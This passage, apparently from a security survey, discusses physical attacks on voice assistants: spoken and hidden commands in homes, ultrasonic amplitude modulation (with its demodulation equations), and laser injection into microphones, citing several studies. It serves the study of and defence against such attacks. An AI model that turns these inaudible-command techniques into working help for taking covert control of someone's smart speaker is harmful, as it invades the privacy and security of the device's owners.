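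They also tested who would hear such commands in three households. Everyone in the same room heard the command and Alexa's reply. So did most people in adjacent rooms, although one person behind a closed door thought the sound was somebody talking outside. Nobody in a more distant room heard the words, but one person thought Alexa had said something. An attacker who knows where people are can therefore use plain speech even when the home is not empty. In a survey of 18 Echo owners, about two-thirds said they never turned off the microphone, so most of these devices would still be listening at night.

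The objection is convincing for an attacker who can choose when to play the audio, but weaker for one who hides a command in a song or a video, because people are usually in the room when they play these. A spoken command would alert them, and they could cancel the action or report the recording. Burger King's advertisement attracted attention within hours because people could hear the command. A hidden command might work for longer before anybody traced it.

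Even when people do not notice a hidden command, they may hear the assistant repeat the request, ask a question or say that it has finished, or they may see a light go out. They may still not suspect an attack. When Esposito and colleagues secretly put their own app between users and Alexa, all the users noticed slow and wrong replies but blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device. Hidden commands are therefore most useful when people are present, the attacker cannot choose a better time, and the action is quiet or easy to mistake for a fault.

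### Ultrasound and light

Other physical attacks avoid this problem by sending an ordinary command in a form that people cannot hear. In an ultrasonic attack, the attacker uses the command $s(t)$ to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency $f_c$ above the range of human hearing:

$$u(t)=[1+m\,s(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t),$$

where $m$ sets how strongly the command varies the tone. The microphone's slight non-linearity adds a small part proportional to the square of this signal, which is

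$$u(t)^2=\tfrac12[1+m\,s(t)]^2\,[1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)].$$

The device filters out the part at twice the ultrasonic frequency. The remaining signal contains the original command, $m\,s(t)$, along with a constant and some distortion. The volunteers in Liu and colleagues' phone tests rarely noticed these attacks. Esposito and colleagues also describe work by Yan and colleagues, who sent ultrasonic commands through solid material instead of air.

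Laser injection uses light instead of sound to send commands to a microphone. Sugawara and colleagues varied the brightness of a laser beam aimed at a microphone's opening, and the device responded as if it had received sound. Esposito and colleagues cite a range of more than 100 metres for this attack. Reverberation does not affect the beam, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the recogniser, but a curtain can block the light.

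Both methods deliver a plain command without human listeners noticing and without an adversarial perturbation, so they are strong alternatives for an attacker targeting a particular device. Unlike adversarial audio, neither can spread in an ordinary sound file.
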